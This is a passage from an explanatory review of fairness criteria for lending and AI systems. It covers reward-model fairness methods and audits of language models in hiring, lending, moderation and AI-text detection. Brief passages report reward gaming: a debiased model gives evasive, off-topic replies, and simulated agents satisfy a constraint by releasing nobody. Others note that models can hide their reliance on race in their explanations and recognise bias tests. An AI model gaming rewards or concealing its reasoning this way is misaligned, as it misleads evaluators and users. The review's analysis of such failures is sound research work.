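A lender can therefore face a state claim over a gap between groups even though federal law forbids it to close that gap with separate cutoffs. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar complaint in a lawsuit against New Jersey, saying that the state's new rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Separate cutoffs do create this conflict, but a lender can often reduce a gap in other ways, such as by dropping a requirement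 that predicts repayment poorly.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

European data protection law also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring tools. Their providers may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

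The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, began as a European Commission proposal to extend this permission to companies that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. The extension matters for chatbots because most of them are not high-risk. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so a developer who compares women with men doesn't need this permission, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

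### Estimating race from a name and address

When lenders can't ask about race, regulators and researchers often estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial makeup of the people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all groups must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are black and 40% are white, so the odds that a person with that surname is black are 1.5 to 1. If a neighborhood is home to four times as large a share of the country's black population as of its white population, the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If that ratio is reversed, the probability falls to 27%.

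If an auditor put everyone in their most likely group, about one in seven people with an 86% estimate would be in the wrong group. The formula also assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each race. The FTC repeats a criticism that the method has "high error rates for racial minorities", but it cites a senator's letter and gives no figures. The CFPB has used the method to gather evidence of disparate impact. Coots and colleagues estimated group membership from names and locations, as did Alcarva, so similar errors could affect their results.

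### How errors in the group distort the gaps

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and half of each group would repay a loan. A lender approves 400 people in A who would repay and 100 who would not. In B, it approves 300 who would repay and 100 who would not. The selection rates are 50% for A and 40% for B, and the true positive rates are 80% for A and 60% for B. An auditor's method classifies everyone in A correctly but misclassifies 200 people in B as members of A, including 100 who would repay and 100 who would not.

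| | Real gap | Measured gap if the errors are random | Measured gap if the errors fall on people likelier to be approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 10 points | 8.3 points | 14.6 points |
| True positive rate | 20 points | 16.7 points | 29.2 points |

In the random case, the lender approved 60 of the misplaced good borrowers and 20 of the misplaced bad ones, the same proportions as in the rest of B. Mixing these people into A makes the groups look more alike. If u is the share of the people placed in A who really belong there, and v is the same share for B, then

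measured gap = real gap × (u + v − 1)

Here u is 83% and v is 100%, so both gaps shrink by a sixth. The same formula works for true positive rates if u and v are calculated using only qualified people.

In the last column, the lender approved 90 of the misplaced good borrowers instead of 60. This could happen if the method tends to misplace people in B who live in richer, mostly A neighborhoods and have better credit. Removing them from B makes the lender look harsher towards B than it is.

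The two measures can be wrong in opposite directions. If the lender approved 80 of the misplaced good borrowers and none of the bad ones, the measured selection gap would be too small, at 8.3 points, and the measured true positive gap would be too large, at 25 points.

When the errors are random, an auditor can correct the measured gap by dividing it by u + v − 1. This requires a sample of people whose groups are known. The correction increases the margin of error by the same factor as the gap, so both double if u and v are each 75%.

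Estimated groups cause a further problem if a lender uses them to set cutoffs. The 200 members of B who were misplaced in A would face the cutoff for A, so a lower cutoff for B would not help them.

### Guessing the groups of AI users

Developers of AI services usually don't know a user's race or sex, so to compare groups they have to guess from what users write. A name is a weak clue because the only one a user mentions may be someone else's, as in a request for help with a reference letter. Dialect identifies some speakers, but many people switch to a standard form of the language when they write.

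The topic of a question is an especially risky clue to a user's group because it also affects how well the system performs. Suppose a developer counts everyone who asks about pregnancy as a woman and everyone who asks about car repairs as a man. If pregnancy questions are harder to answer well, the system will appear to serve women worse, even if it gives women and men equally good answers to the same question. The developer could compare answers within each topic, but would then need another way to tell which users are women and which are men.

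The group is easier to identify when it is a property of the message. If a safety filter has to treat messages in two dialects equally, people can identify the dialect by reading the messages, without guessing who wrote them. The developer could then set a separate threshold for each dialect. But anyone who discovered that the filter was more lenient towards one dialect would have a reason to write harmful messages in it.

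A developer can also write test messages that differ only in a name or dialect, so they know the group from the start. These tests show how the system reacts to the name or dialect, but not how well it serves its users.

### A cost of both criteria

The need for group data gives little reason to prefer either demographic parity or equal opportunity over the other. Both require it, and separate cutoffs are equally hard to defend under American law in either case. In the four-band example, hiding group membership cost the lender 16 points of its maximum profit under parity and 13 under equal opportunity.

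Demographic parity is easier to check than equal opportunity because it requires only the total applications and approvals for each group. Checking equal opportunity requires data that link each person's group to their outcome. Public mortgage data, for example, include each applicant's race and the lender's decision, but not whether the borrower later repaid. A researcher can calculate the gap in approval rates from these records, but would have to match them with repayment data to estimate the gap in true positive rates.

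In AI systems, the label and the guess about a user's group may come from the same text, so their errors can be related. If raters mark down answers to messages in a certain dialect, and the developer uses that dialect to identify the group, the users whose answers are mislabeled will also be the ones most reliably assigned to the group. Group members who write in the standard language will more often be assigned to other groups. The group's measured true positive rate would then mostly reflect the users with the least reliable labels. The selection rate does not use labels, so only errors in group membership would affect it.

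## Fairness constraints in training language models

Chatbot developers usually steer their systems with a reward model, which scores possible answers. To build one, they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores gives the predicted preference:

chance that people prefer answer 1 = σ(r₁ − r₂)

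Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

The developer then trains the language model to maximize

average score − β × distance from the original model

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure, and β (beta) sets how strongly training keeps the language model close to its original behavior. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

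Both steps depend only on differences in score between answers to the same request. If a reward model added 5 points to every answer to a mathematics question, its predicted preferences and the ideal language model would stay the same.

### Whose group it is

A fairness criterion can apply to groups of users, groups of people described in the text, or groups of annotators who chose between the answers. A reward model can be fair to one of these and unfair to another. For example, it might predict the preferences of male and female annotators equally well but give high scores to sexist answers if both groups tend to choose them.

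In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) present FARO, a method that adds a fairness constraint to reward-model training. The constraint can apply to groups described in a prompt or to groups of users. The objective has the same Lagrangian form as other constrained training, with a loss that measures how poorly the reward model's scores predict people's choices. The constraint's requirements depend on how the method translates each fairness criterion from people to pairs of answers.

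### Demographic parity as equal accuracy

Let p be the probability that the reward model assigns to the answer the annotator preferred. Under FARO's version of demographic parity, the average of p must be the same in every group:

average p in group A = average p in group B

In lending, the "positive" event is approving an applicant, whether or not that person would repay. In FARO, the positive event is ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one, so demographic parity resembles equal accuracy across groups more than equal approval rates.

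It also removes the usual difference between demographic parity and equal opportunity. Every pair in the data has a preferred answer, and the reward model is right whenever it ranks that answer higher. In effect, every case is positive, so the base rate is 100% in every group and the selection rate equals the true positive rate. Differences in base rates therefore can't cause problems for this version of parity, but it needs labels, so biased annotators can distort it.

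Parity can still have drawbacks if people in one group agree with each other less. Suppose that 85% of annotators in A would choose the same answer to a typical request, but only 70% in B. A calibrated reward model gives those answers probabilities of 85% and 70%. The average probability p that it gives to an annotator's choice is then 74.5% in A (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) and 58% in B.

Even if the model were completely certain of the majority's choice, B's average would rise only to 70%, so the model has to become less certain about A. If its predictions for B stay the same, it must treat A's 85% preference as 61%. It still ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the lead of A's preferred answers shrinks from 1.73 points to 0.47, so training pushes the language model less strongly toward them. This is levelling down, because people in B get no better answers.

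### What equalized odds conditions on

Equalized odds normally compares people with the same true outcome. Choi and colleagues instead condition on whether the reward model ranked each pair correctly. Their version requires the average p to match across groups among the pairs the model ranked correctly, and also among the pairs it ranked incorrectly.

This version of equalized odds is described as equalizing true and false positive rates, but it equalizes only how confident the model is. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of group A's pairs correctly and 60% of group B's. If its average p is 0.8 for correctly ranked pairs and 0.3 for the others in both groups, it satisfies the constraint even though it misranks B's pairs four times as often as A's. FARO's demographic parity would detect the difference, because the overall averages of p are 0.75 for A and 0.6 for B.

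### Whether a fair reward makes a fair language model

One of the two guarantees that Choi and colleagues give limits how far the reward model can miss its fairness target. Part of that limit depends on the size of the smallest group, and it halves only when the group has four times as much data. The proof assumes that averaging the settings of several models can't produce a larger gap than the average of their gaps, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also assumes that the gap in average p is at least as large as the gap in actual rankings. This can fail too because, as with other surrogate constraints, decisions can be unequal even when the averages are equal.

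The other guarantee is that a language model trained on a fair reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. A smaller gap in the reward doesn't always lead to a smaller gap in the trained model, although the proof includes the claim that it does. In an invented counterexample, each request has one good answer and one bad one, the annotators always prefer the good one, and β is 1.

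| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers from the original language model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Average p under an ordinary reward | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Good answers after training on it | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Average p under a fair reward | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| Good answers after training on it | 89% | 75% | 14 points |

The ordinary reward happens to favor the group that the original language model served worse, so the two errors cancel. The fair reward treats the groups alike, so most of the original gap remains. A developer therefore has to test the language model for fairness even if the reward model has passed a fairness test.

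Another result is that training can widen a gap by at most √(2 × KL divergence). Once the divergence reaches 0.5, this limit is 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out.

### What the constraints cost on census data

Choi and colleagues also tested FARO on an ordinary prediction task, using American census data on employment. The table gives their results in percentages, with gaps in percentage points.

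| | No constraint | Adjusted after training | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7 ± 1.9 | 87.9 ± 1.4 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 88.4 ± 1.9 |
| Selection gap | 3.7 ± 2.6 | 2.6 ± 2.1 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 1.2 ± 1.0 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 11.2 ± 13.2 | 10.9 ± 10.5 | 11.1 ± 7.1 | 7.3 ± 3.7 |

Neither constraint reduced accuracy. The parity constraint removed most of the selection gap but left the equalized-odds gap almost unchanged. The equalized-odds constraint reduced both gaps.

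The error bars make most of these comparisons uncertain. Choi and colleagues do not say what "±" measures or how many runs they made. The average accuracies differ by about a point, which is less than the error on any of them. Without a constraint, the error on the equalized-odds gap is larger than the gap itself, so the fall from 11.2 to 7.3 could easily be chance. The fall in the selection gap from 3.7 to 0.7 is more convincing, though the ranges still overlap slightly.

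The test also couldn't have shown a large loss of accuracy, because the selection gap was less than 4 points to begin with and small adjustments reduce accuracy by disproportionately little. Accuracy doesn't reflect the high cost of a default, either. So these results don't contradict the 2016 credit-score study.

### Results on language-model benchmarks

For the language-model tests, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences grouped by people's social backgrounds, and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't include enough information to answer them, so the right response is that nobody can tell. The table gives the bias score on these questions. A score of zero means no lean towards or against stereotypes.

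| | Original language model | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 |

Demographic parity reduced bias more than equalized odds in all three models. Accuracy on the same questions changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 points.

In another test, each reward model picked one of ten answers written by a language model, and a separate program scored the chosen answer's toxicity. For Gemma, the chosen answers were 0.71 times as toxic as ordinary answers with the baseline, 0.46 times with the parity constraint, and 0.19 times with equalized odds. The other two models improved much less.

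The constraints may not account for all of this improvement. The BBQ comparison uses the original language model as its baseline, not a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data. The groups also changed, from the people who gave the preferences in PRISM to the people described in the BBQ questions. Choi and colleagues report how much the fairness gaps shrank but not how large they remained. In both tests, the reward model only chose among finished answers, which does not show whether fairness persists after further training.

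### Equal average scores across academic fields

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, defined demographic parity for reward models differently, requiring the average score to be the same for every group. They chose this definition because people in different groups may ask different questions, which tests that change "he" to "she" in a prompt don't account for.

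Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had not published users' requests with demographic data, so the researchers used papers from the preprint server arXiv. They collected 2,000 titles and abstracts in each of eight fields, including physics, mathematics and economics. They turned each title into a request for an abstract and used the real abstract as the answer. Eight reward models then scored all 16,000 answers.

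In every model, average scores differed significantly for between 23 and 26 of the 28 possible pairs of fields. To compare models, Song and colleagues divided the largest gap between fields by the model's average score. The result was −112% for one model, whose average score was negative, and ranged from 10% for ArmoRM to 263% for Tulu among the others. The two models that ranked highest on a general quality test had the smallest gaps, and Song and colleagues concluded that better reward models are also fairer.

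That conclusion depends on the zero point of each model's scale. If scores average 1 in one field and 2 in another, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9% without changing how the model ranks any pair of answers. Training on pairs of answers doesn't set the zero point, so this measure can make models that rank answers identically look very different.

The published F-statistics allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the scale. With eight groups and 16,000 answers, the share of the variation in scores that field accounts for is

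7F/(7F + 15,992)

This gives 3% for ArmoRM, 14% for Tulu, 16% for Nemotron and 18% for the model with the largest share. Nemotron ranked first on the quality test and had a normalized gap of only 12%, but by this measure it is the second most uneven of the eight models. With so many answers, even the 3% is highly statistically significant.

### Are the abstracts equally good?

Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equally good in every field because experts wrote them. Expert authorship makes the abstracts competent, but it doesn't make them equally good answers to the request. Fields have different conventions about length, notation and how much background to give, and a chatbot user might reasonably prefer some of these to others. If quality differs between fields, unequal average scores could be correct.

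The reward models also differ in which fields they score highly. Five of the other seven closely match Nemotron's pattern across fields, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.99. ArmoRM and Eurus have negative correlations with Nemotron, of −0.26 and −0.74, so the models can't all be measuring the same true quality. The agreement among the others isn't strong evidence that they measure it, since similar training data could produce that agreement and eight fields are few points for a correlation.

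Some of the differences probably come from features other than quality. In RM-Mistral-7B, one of the eight models, *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six preferences that a language model might exploit to raise its score. A better fairness test would damage some abstracts in each field, for example by inserting errors, and check how often the reward model scores the original higher than the damaged version. This would measure accuracy within each field without assuming that mathematicians and economists write equally good abstracts.

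Academic fields are also an odd choice of social group. Song and colleagues treat them as occupations, but a field here is a property of the text, so the group can't be separated from the topic. And few physicists use a chatbot mainly to write abstracts. The study shows that average scores vary by subject, but not whether reward models serve women and men, or richer and poorer users, equally well.

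### When average scores matter

A lower average score for answers about mathematics doesn't necessarily harm mathematicians, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a request doesn't change which language model is ideal. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, explicitly removes such constants by generating several answers to each request and subtracting their average score from each answer's score.

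The average score matters when developers compare scores across requests, for example to keep only the highest-scoring answers as training data. A reward model that gives mathematics answers low scores would then exclude many of them, which is a selection gap in the ordinary sense. In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a large difference in average scores between requests that test helpfulness and requests that test harmlessness. The preferred answers to harmlessness requests averaged −4.15, lower than the *rejected* answers to helpfulness requests, which averaged −2.26.

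Ouyang and colleagues added a fairness term that favors a similar margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers across pairs. A constant added to both scores in a pair cancels out of the margin, so the term can affect average scores only indirectly, but they report that scores for the two kinds of request became more alike. The reward model's accuracy barely changed, from 73.8% without the method to 73.6% and 74.0% with two versions of it. The fairer reward models also showed a smaller difference in scores between more and less stereotypical sentences. When the researchers used the term to train language models directly, a small weight improved the quality of answers and a large weight reduced it.

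### The argument that general-purpose models cannot be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that group fairness criteria don't extend to general-purpose language models, because these models have no fixed population, use or list of sensitive characteristics. This objection applies even to a well-designed reward model.

The same model can satisfy a fairness criterion for one population and fail it for another. Suppose a hiring model recognizes 90% of qualified people with conventional résumés and 50% of those with unusual ones. In a city where half of the qualified people in each group have conventional résumés, both groups have a true positive rate of 70%. In another city, 80% of the qualified people in group A and 40% of those in group B have conventional résumés, so the rates are 82% and 66%. An employer can test the model on local applicants,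 but a developer can't test a chatbot on every population that will use it.

Whether a model should use a sensitive characteristic depends on the task. A lender should usually ignore a person's sex, while a doctor may need to consider it. Anthis and colleagues argue that removing every characteristic that could be sensitive in some task would leave the model too little information to be useful. They add that combining two fair models can produce an unfair system. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that group criteria need clear class labels, which most generated text lacks.

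Ranking pairs of answers provides a yes-or-no outcome for any request, so FARO can apply the criteria without choosing a specific use. But the result then depends on the data, because equal accuracy on one mixture of requests and annotators doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on another.

A more practical approach is to apply the criteria to one use of a model at a time. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes doing this for closed language models by adjusting their outputs. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to score steps of reasoning for bias, then used it in predicting reoffending, moderating comments and identifying people's occupations from biographies. For each case, a language model wrote 32 chains of reasoning, and those with higher fairness scores got more weight in the vote on the final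 answer.

With a Llama model, this reduced the equal opportunity gap in all three tasks without a significant loss of accuracy, but large gaps remained. For comments that mention Christians or Muslims, the equalized-odds gap started above 60 points and fell by a little over 10. With a Mistral model on the COMPAS records, the equalized-odds gap shrank, but the equal opportunity gap was wider than in an unweighted vote.

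These experiments support fairness testing for particular tasks, each with its own labels and groups. Anthis and colleagues accept that such testing is possible and useful. They also say that their argument is not mathematical, that new criteria might avoid the problems, and that they haven't measured how far models can partly satisfy existing criteria. Their paper's title therefore overstates their argument, which gives good reasons not to certify a chatbot as fair in general, but no good reason to stop measuring its true positive rates when it screens job applicants.

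### Fairness in reinforcement learning

Penalizing a gap between groups is awkward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error using a reward. The gap is a property of a whole set of answers, while training usually rewards answers one by one. GRPO, for example, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, so if a developer gave every answer in a batch the same penalty for the batch's gap, the penalty would cancel out. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) penalizes differences in reward between groups, but for simulated agents rather than language models.

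Researchers working on language models have used indirect methods to pursue fairness. In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained models to diagnose disease from medical images, with a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. They gave more weight to patients from groups that were small or that the model diagnosed poorly. If the model does equally well on two groups but one has 100 times as many cases, this weighting raises the smaller group's share of the training signal from about 1% to 9%.

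| | QoQ-Med3: GRPO | QoQ-Med3: EQPO | MedGemma: GRPO | MedGemma: EQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 10.4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Predictive parity gap | 16.6 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 11.7 |

Accuracy rose in both models, but each improved on only one fairness criterion. In MedGemma, results improved for 25 of 33 patient groups, so the method mostly avoided levelling down. It can't help with cases where every attempted diagnosis is wrong, because all the attempts then score the same and GRPO's signal is zero regardless of any extra weight.

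A model has little opportunity to exploit this reward because it has to give the correct diagnosis. The risk is greater when the reward is another model's rating of bias. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly designed reward can produce superficial improvement, and recommends combining a fairness score with measures of quality.

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained Phi-2, a small language model, using scores from a program that rates how biased a text is. The model's toxicity score on one benchmark halved, and its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 27.5% to 31.2%. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, BBQ accuracy fell under every training method they tried.

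Some of Phi-2's answers suggest that it also learned to avoid the subject. When asked to fill a blank with "he/she", it wrote "the activist". When given a hostile comment about a jihadist in the White House, it replied with a remark about a friend who had served in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues consider both responses desirable and point out that the model's score on a test of factual knowledge did not fall. But that test doesn't measure whether the model follows instructions about gender or stays on topic when a prompt mentions religion. An irrelevant but harmless reply is an easy way to get a good bias score, so I would call this possible gaming, though a few examples aren't enough to establish it.

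The clearest case of a model meeting a fairness constraint without making useful decisions comes from a simulation that didn't involve a language model. Valdrighi and colleagues trained agents to decide which defendants to release, under an equal opportunity constraint and with a large penalty for releasing someone who reoffends. Two of the methods produced agents that released nobody. This made the equal opportunity gap zero but kept every defendant who would not have reoffended in jail.

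Using Hall and colleagues' reasoning scores as a training reward could create a different problem. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the labels for their scoring model, tended to flag any mention of a group as biased. In one example, reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but relied on other evidence scored 0.744, while reasoning that relied on the stereotype scored 0.745. A language model trained on these scores could learn to stop mentioning race while still using it. Hall and colleagues avoided this by scoring only reasoning that the model had already written, without using the scores to train it. A developer who did train on such scores would need to check the decisions separately from the explanations, as *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) does by measuring how often a model gives stereotyped answers and how often its explanations mention using the protected characteristic.

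## Fairness constraints on deployed AI decisions

Suppose a chatbot company runs a safety filter on requests from two groups of users, who write in different dialects. Each group sends 100,000 requests a week. In group A, 1% of the requests are harmful, and in group B, 3% are. The filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 3,000 |
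| Harmful and blocked | 900 | 2,700 |
| Harmless requests | 99,000 | 97,000 |
| Harmless and blocked | 1,980 | 1,940 |
| Blocked in all | 2,880 | 4,640 |

If "selected" means let through and "qualified" means harmless, the filter satisfies equal opportunity, because 98% of harmless requests pass in each group. It also satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity because it blocks 1,760 more requests in B than in A.

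The company could comply by blocking 1,760 more requests in A. Only 100 harmful requests still get through there, so at least 1,660 of the additional blocked requests would be harmless. The filter would then block about 3.7% of A's harmless requests, up from 2%.

The filter could instead block 1,760 fewer requests in B, or do some of each. It wrongly blocks 1,940 requests in B, which is enough to cover the whole reduction, but it blocked them because it couldn't tell them apart from harmful ones. If it released blocked requests at random, about 1,020 of the 1,760 would be harmful, and the harmful requests getting through in B would rise from 300 to about 1,320. Releasing the least suspicious requests first would let somewhat fewer harmful ones through.

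This filter satisfies a ratio test such as the four-fifths rule if the company compares pass rates (97.1% and 95.4%, a ratio of 0.98), but fails it if the company compares block rates (2.9% and 4.6%, a ratio of 0.62).

### If reviewers misjudge one dialect

Now suppose that only 1% of B's requests are really harmful, the same as in A, but reviewers misread the dialect and also label 2,000 harmless requests as harmful. A filter trained on their labels blocks 90% of those 2,000, or 1,800 harmless requests.

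The company's records would be identical to the table above, and the filter would still appear to pass 98% of harmless requests in both groups. In fact, it blocks 3,740 of B's 99,000 harmless requests, or 3.8%, compared with 2% in A. The whole gap of 1,760 blocked requests between the groups now consists of harmless requests.

As in the earlier example of biased labels, only demographic parity would expose the problem, and here blocking fewer requests in B would be the right response. Having people who speak the dialect relabel a sample of requests from B would again show whether the labels are biased. Among 100 requests labeled harmful, they should find about 67 harmless ones if the reviewers were biased in this way, and none if the labels were right.

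### Tests that change only the name

Many audits of language models use no labels. As in audit studies of human employers, the auditor submits the same application under names common in different groups and compares the decisions.

A name-swap test shows whether the name on an application changes the decision, which is close to what American law calls disparate treatment. Every application appears under both kinds of name, so the two sets have equal base rates. A system that ignores names will therefore satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity on the test applications, but it may fail both on real ones. For example, a hiring screen that rejects anybody with a career break would treat "Emily" and "Greg" identically. If more women than men have career breaks, it would still select fewer women, including fewer of the women who would do the job well.

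### Hiring

The largest recent name-swap audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and asked whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favored White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among American employers. Nine of the 13 later models favored Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

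Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one model represents the older generation. The averages also understate how often names mattered. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, 3.0 points, but its answer depended on the name in 15% of pairs, and most of those differences canceled out in the average.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable gaps between groups in five newer models. They made 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the 95% interval included zero.

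Their rankings showed a weakness in the usual design. When the models saw four applications that were identical except for the names, they ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness. When asked what such a request was for, the models said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice the largest group effect, although this difference could be due to chance.

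An audit's finding of no gap means little unless the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.5 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.1 or less. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier research, but they could not do so for lending or triage.

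The result also depends on how the auditor signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could change the size and direction of the measured bias.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared the scores four models gave under Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with those they gave under other surnames. It found no significant difference overall, but some individual differences were large. One model gave the same weakened IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and some of the differences favored each group, so they are better evidence of unstable scoring than of bias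 against one group.

Audits of real applications can find racial gaps that names don't explain. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real applications, after removing names and other personal details. They divided the lowest selection rate of any racial group by the highest. The ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for the language models and was 0.96 for a specialized model made by Eightfold, the hiring-software company where the researchers work.

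Some of these ratios are too uncertain to show whether a model meets the four-fifths rule. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.77, plus or minus 0.07. This ratio compares the selection rate for Native American or Alaska Native candidates (59%) with the rate for Asian candidates (77%). The ratio between Black and White candidates was 0.96.

The labels in this study record whether the employer interviewed, made an offer to or hired the candidate, so they reflect any prejudices the employers had. Eightfold's model, which learned from hiring data, predicted these decisions better than the language models did, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with at most 0.77, but it may not predict job performance better.

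### Loan decisions

Two audits of mortgage decisions reached very different results. The first, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024; revised August 2025), used real American loan applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and the gap was 13.3 percentage points among applicants with low credit scores. It also recommended interest rates that were on average 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Eight models from three companies showed similar patterns, and gaps also appeared when names or cities signaled race instead.

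Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the racial gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates to 0.14 points. The model could therefore do the task without the racial difference, and removing it required no group-specific threshold.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found almost no gap in approval rates when they changed only the names on 1,500 invented mortgage applications. The model Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of applications under White-sounding names and 27.13% under Black-sounding ones. The decision differed in just 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. Because so few decisions differed, the test can rule out an average gap of more than about one percentage point for this model, prompt and set of names. The two audits used different models, prompts and names, so their results don't contradict each other.

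Neither test shows whether real applicants in the two groups are equally likely to repay. Bowen and colleagues found similar rates of late payment among Black and white borrowers, but only for approved loans. Because of these selective labels, the finding doesn't establish the base rates among all applicants.

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) measured both demographic parity and equal opportunity for men and women, using loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They gave ten language models descriptions of the applicants and compared the models' decisions with the recorded outcomes. In their main comparison, the largest equal opportunity gap for any model was 17 points.

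That is less serious than it sounds, because the baseline of random guessing had gaps of 38 points in the German data and 35 in the American data. The datasets had between 614 and 1,451 records, and only a fifth of those were used for testing. Several models also had gaps of exactly zero, as did the simple rules of approving everyone and refusing everyone. The models frequently approved or refused nearly everybody, so a perfect fairness score could mean that a model was not distinguishing between applicants.

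*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an actual lender but could assess only the prices it charged, not its approvals. Such an audit would miss discrimination by a lender that refused a random share of minority applicants and offered fair terms to the rest.

### Moderation and AI-text detection

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services both block harmless speech and let abuse through. Reclaimed slurs and speech that quotes or answers abuse are easy to confuse with abuse. Equal opportunity detects differences between groups in how often harmless speech is blocked, but not in how often abuse is missed, at least under the labels used for the safety filter.

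Auditors who test how AI systems handle dialects need text written by real speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used real tweets because most benchmarks convert standard English into dialect automatically, which underestimates the effect on speakers.

Auditors of AI-text detectors have unusually reliable labels. A document written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is almost certainly human work, so an auditor can count any flag on it as an error. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that, in early tests, seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders.

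Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, found that the problem depends heavily on the detector. They used 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and after editing by a native speaker. For the documents from 2018 to 2022, five of the 13 detectors gave these false positive rates, counting a flag as positive:

| Detector | Original text | Edited text |
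|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

MAGE flagged writers less often when their English sounded more native, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged them more often. Log-rank flagged every document in both versions. Since all the writers were non-native, the study measures the effect of writing style, not the gap between native and non-native writers.

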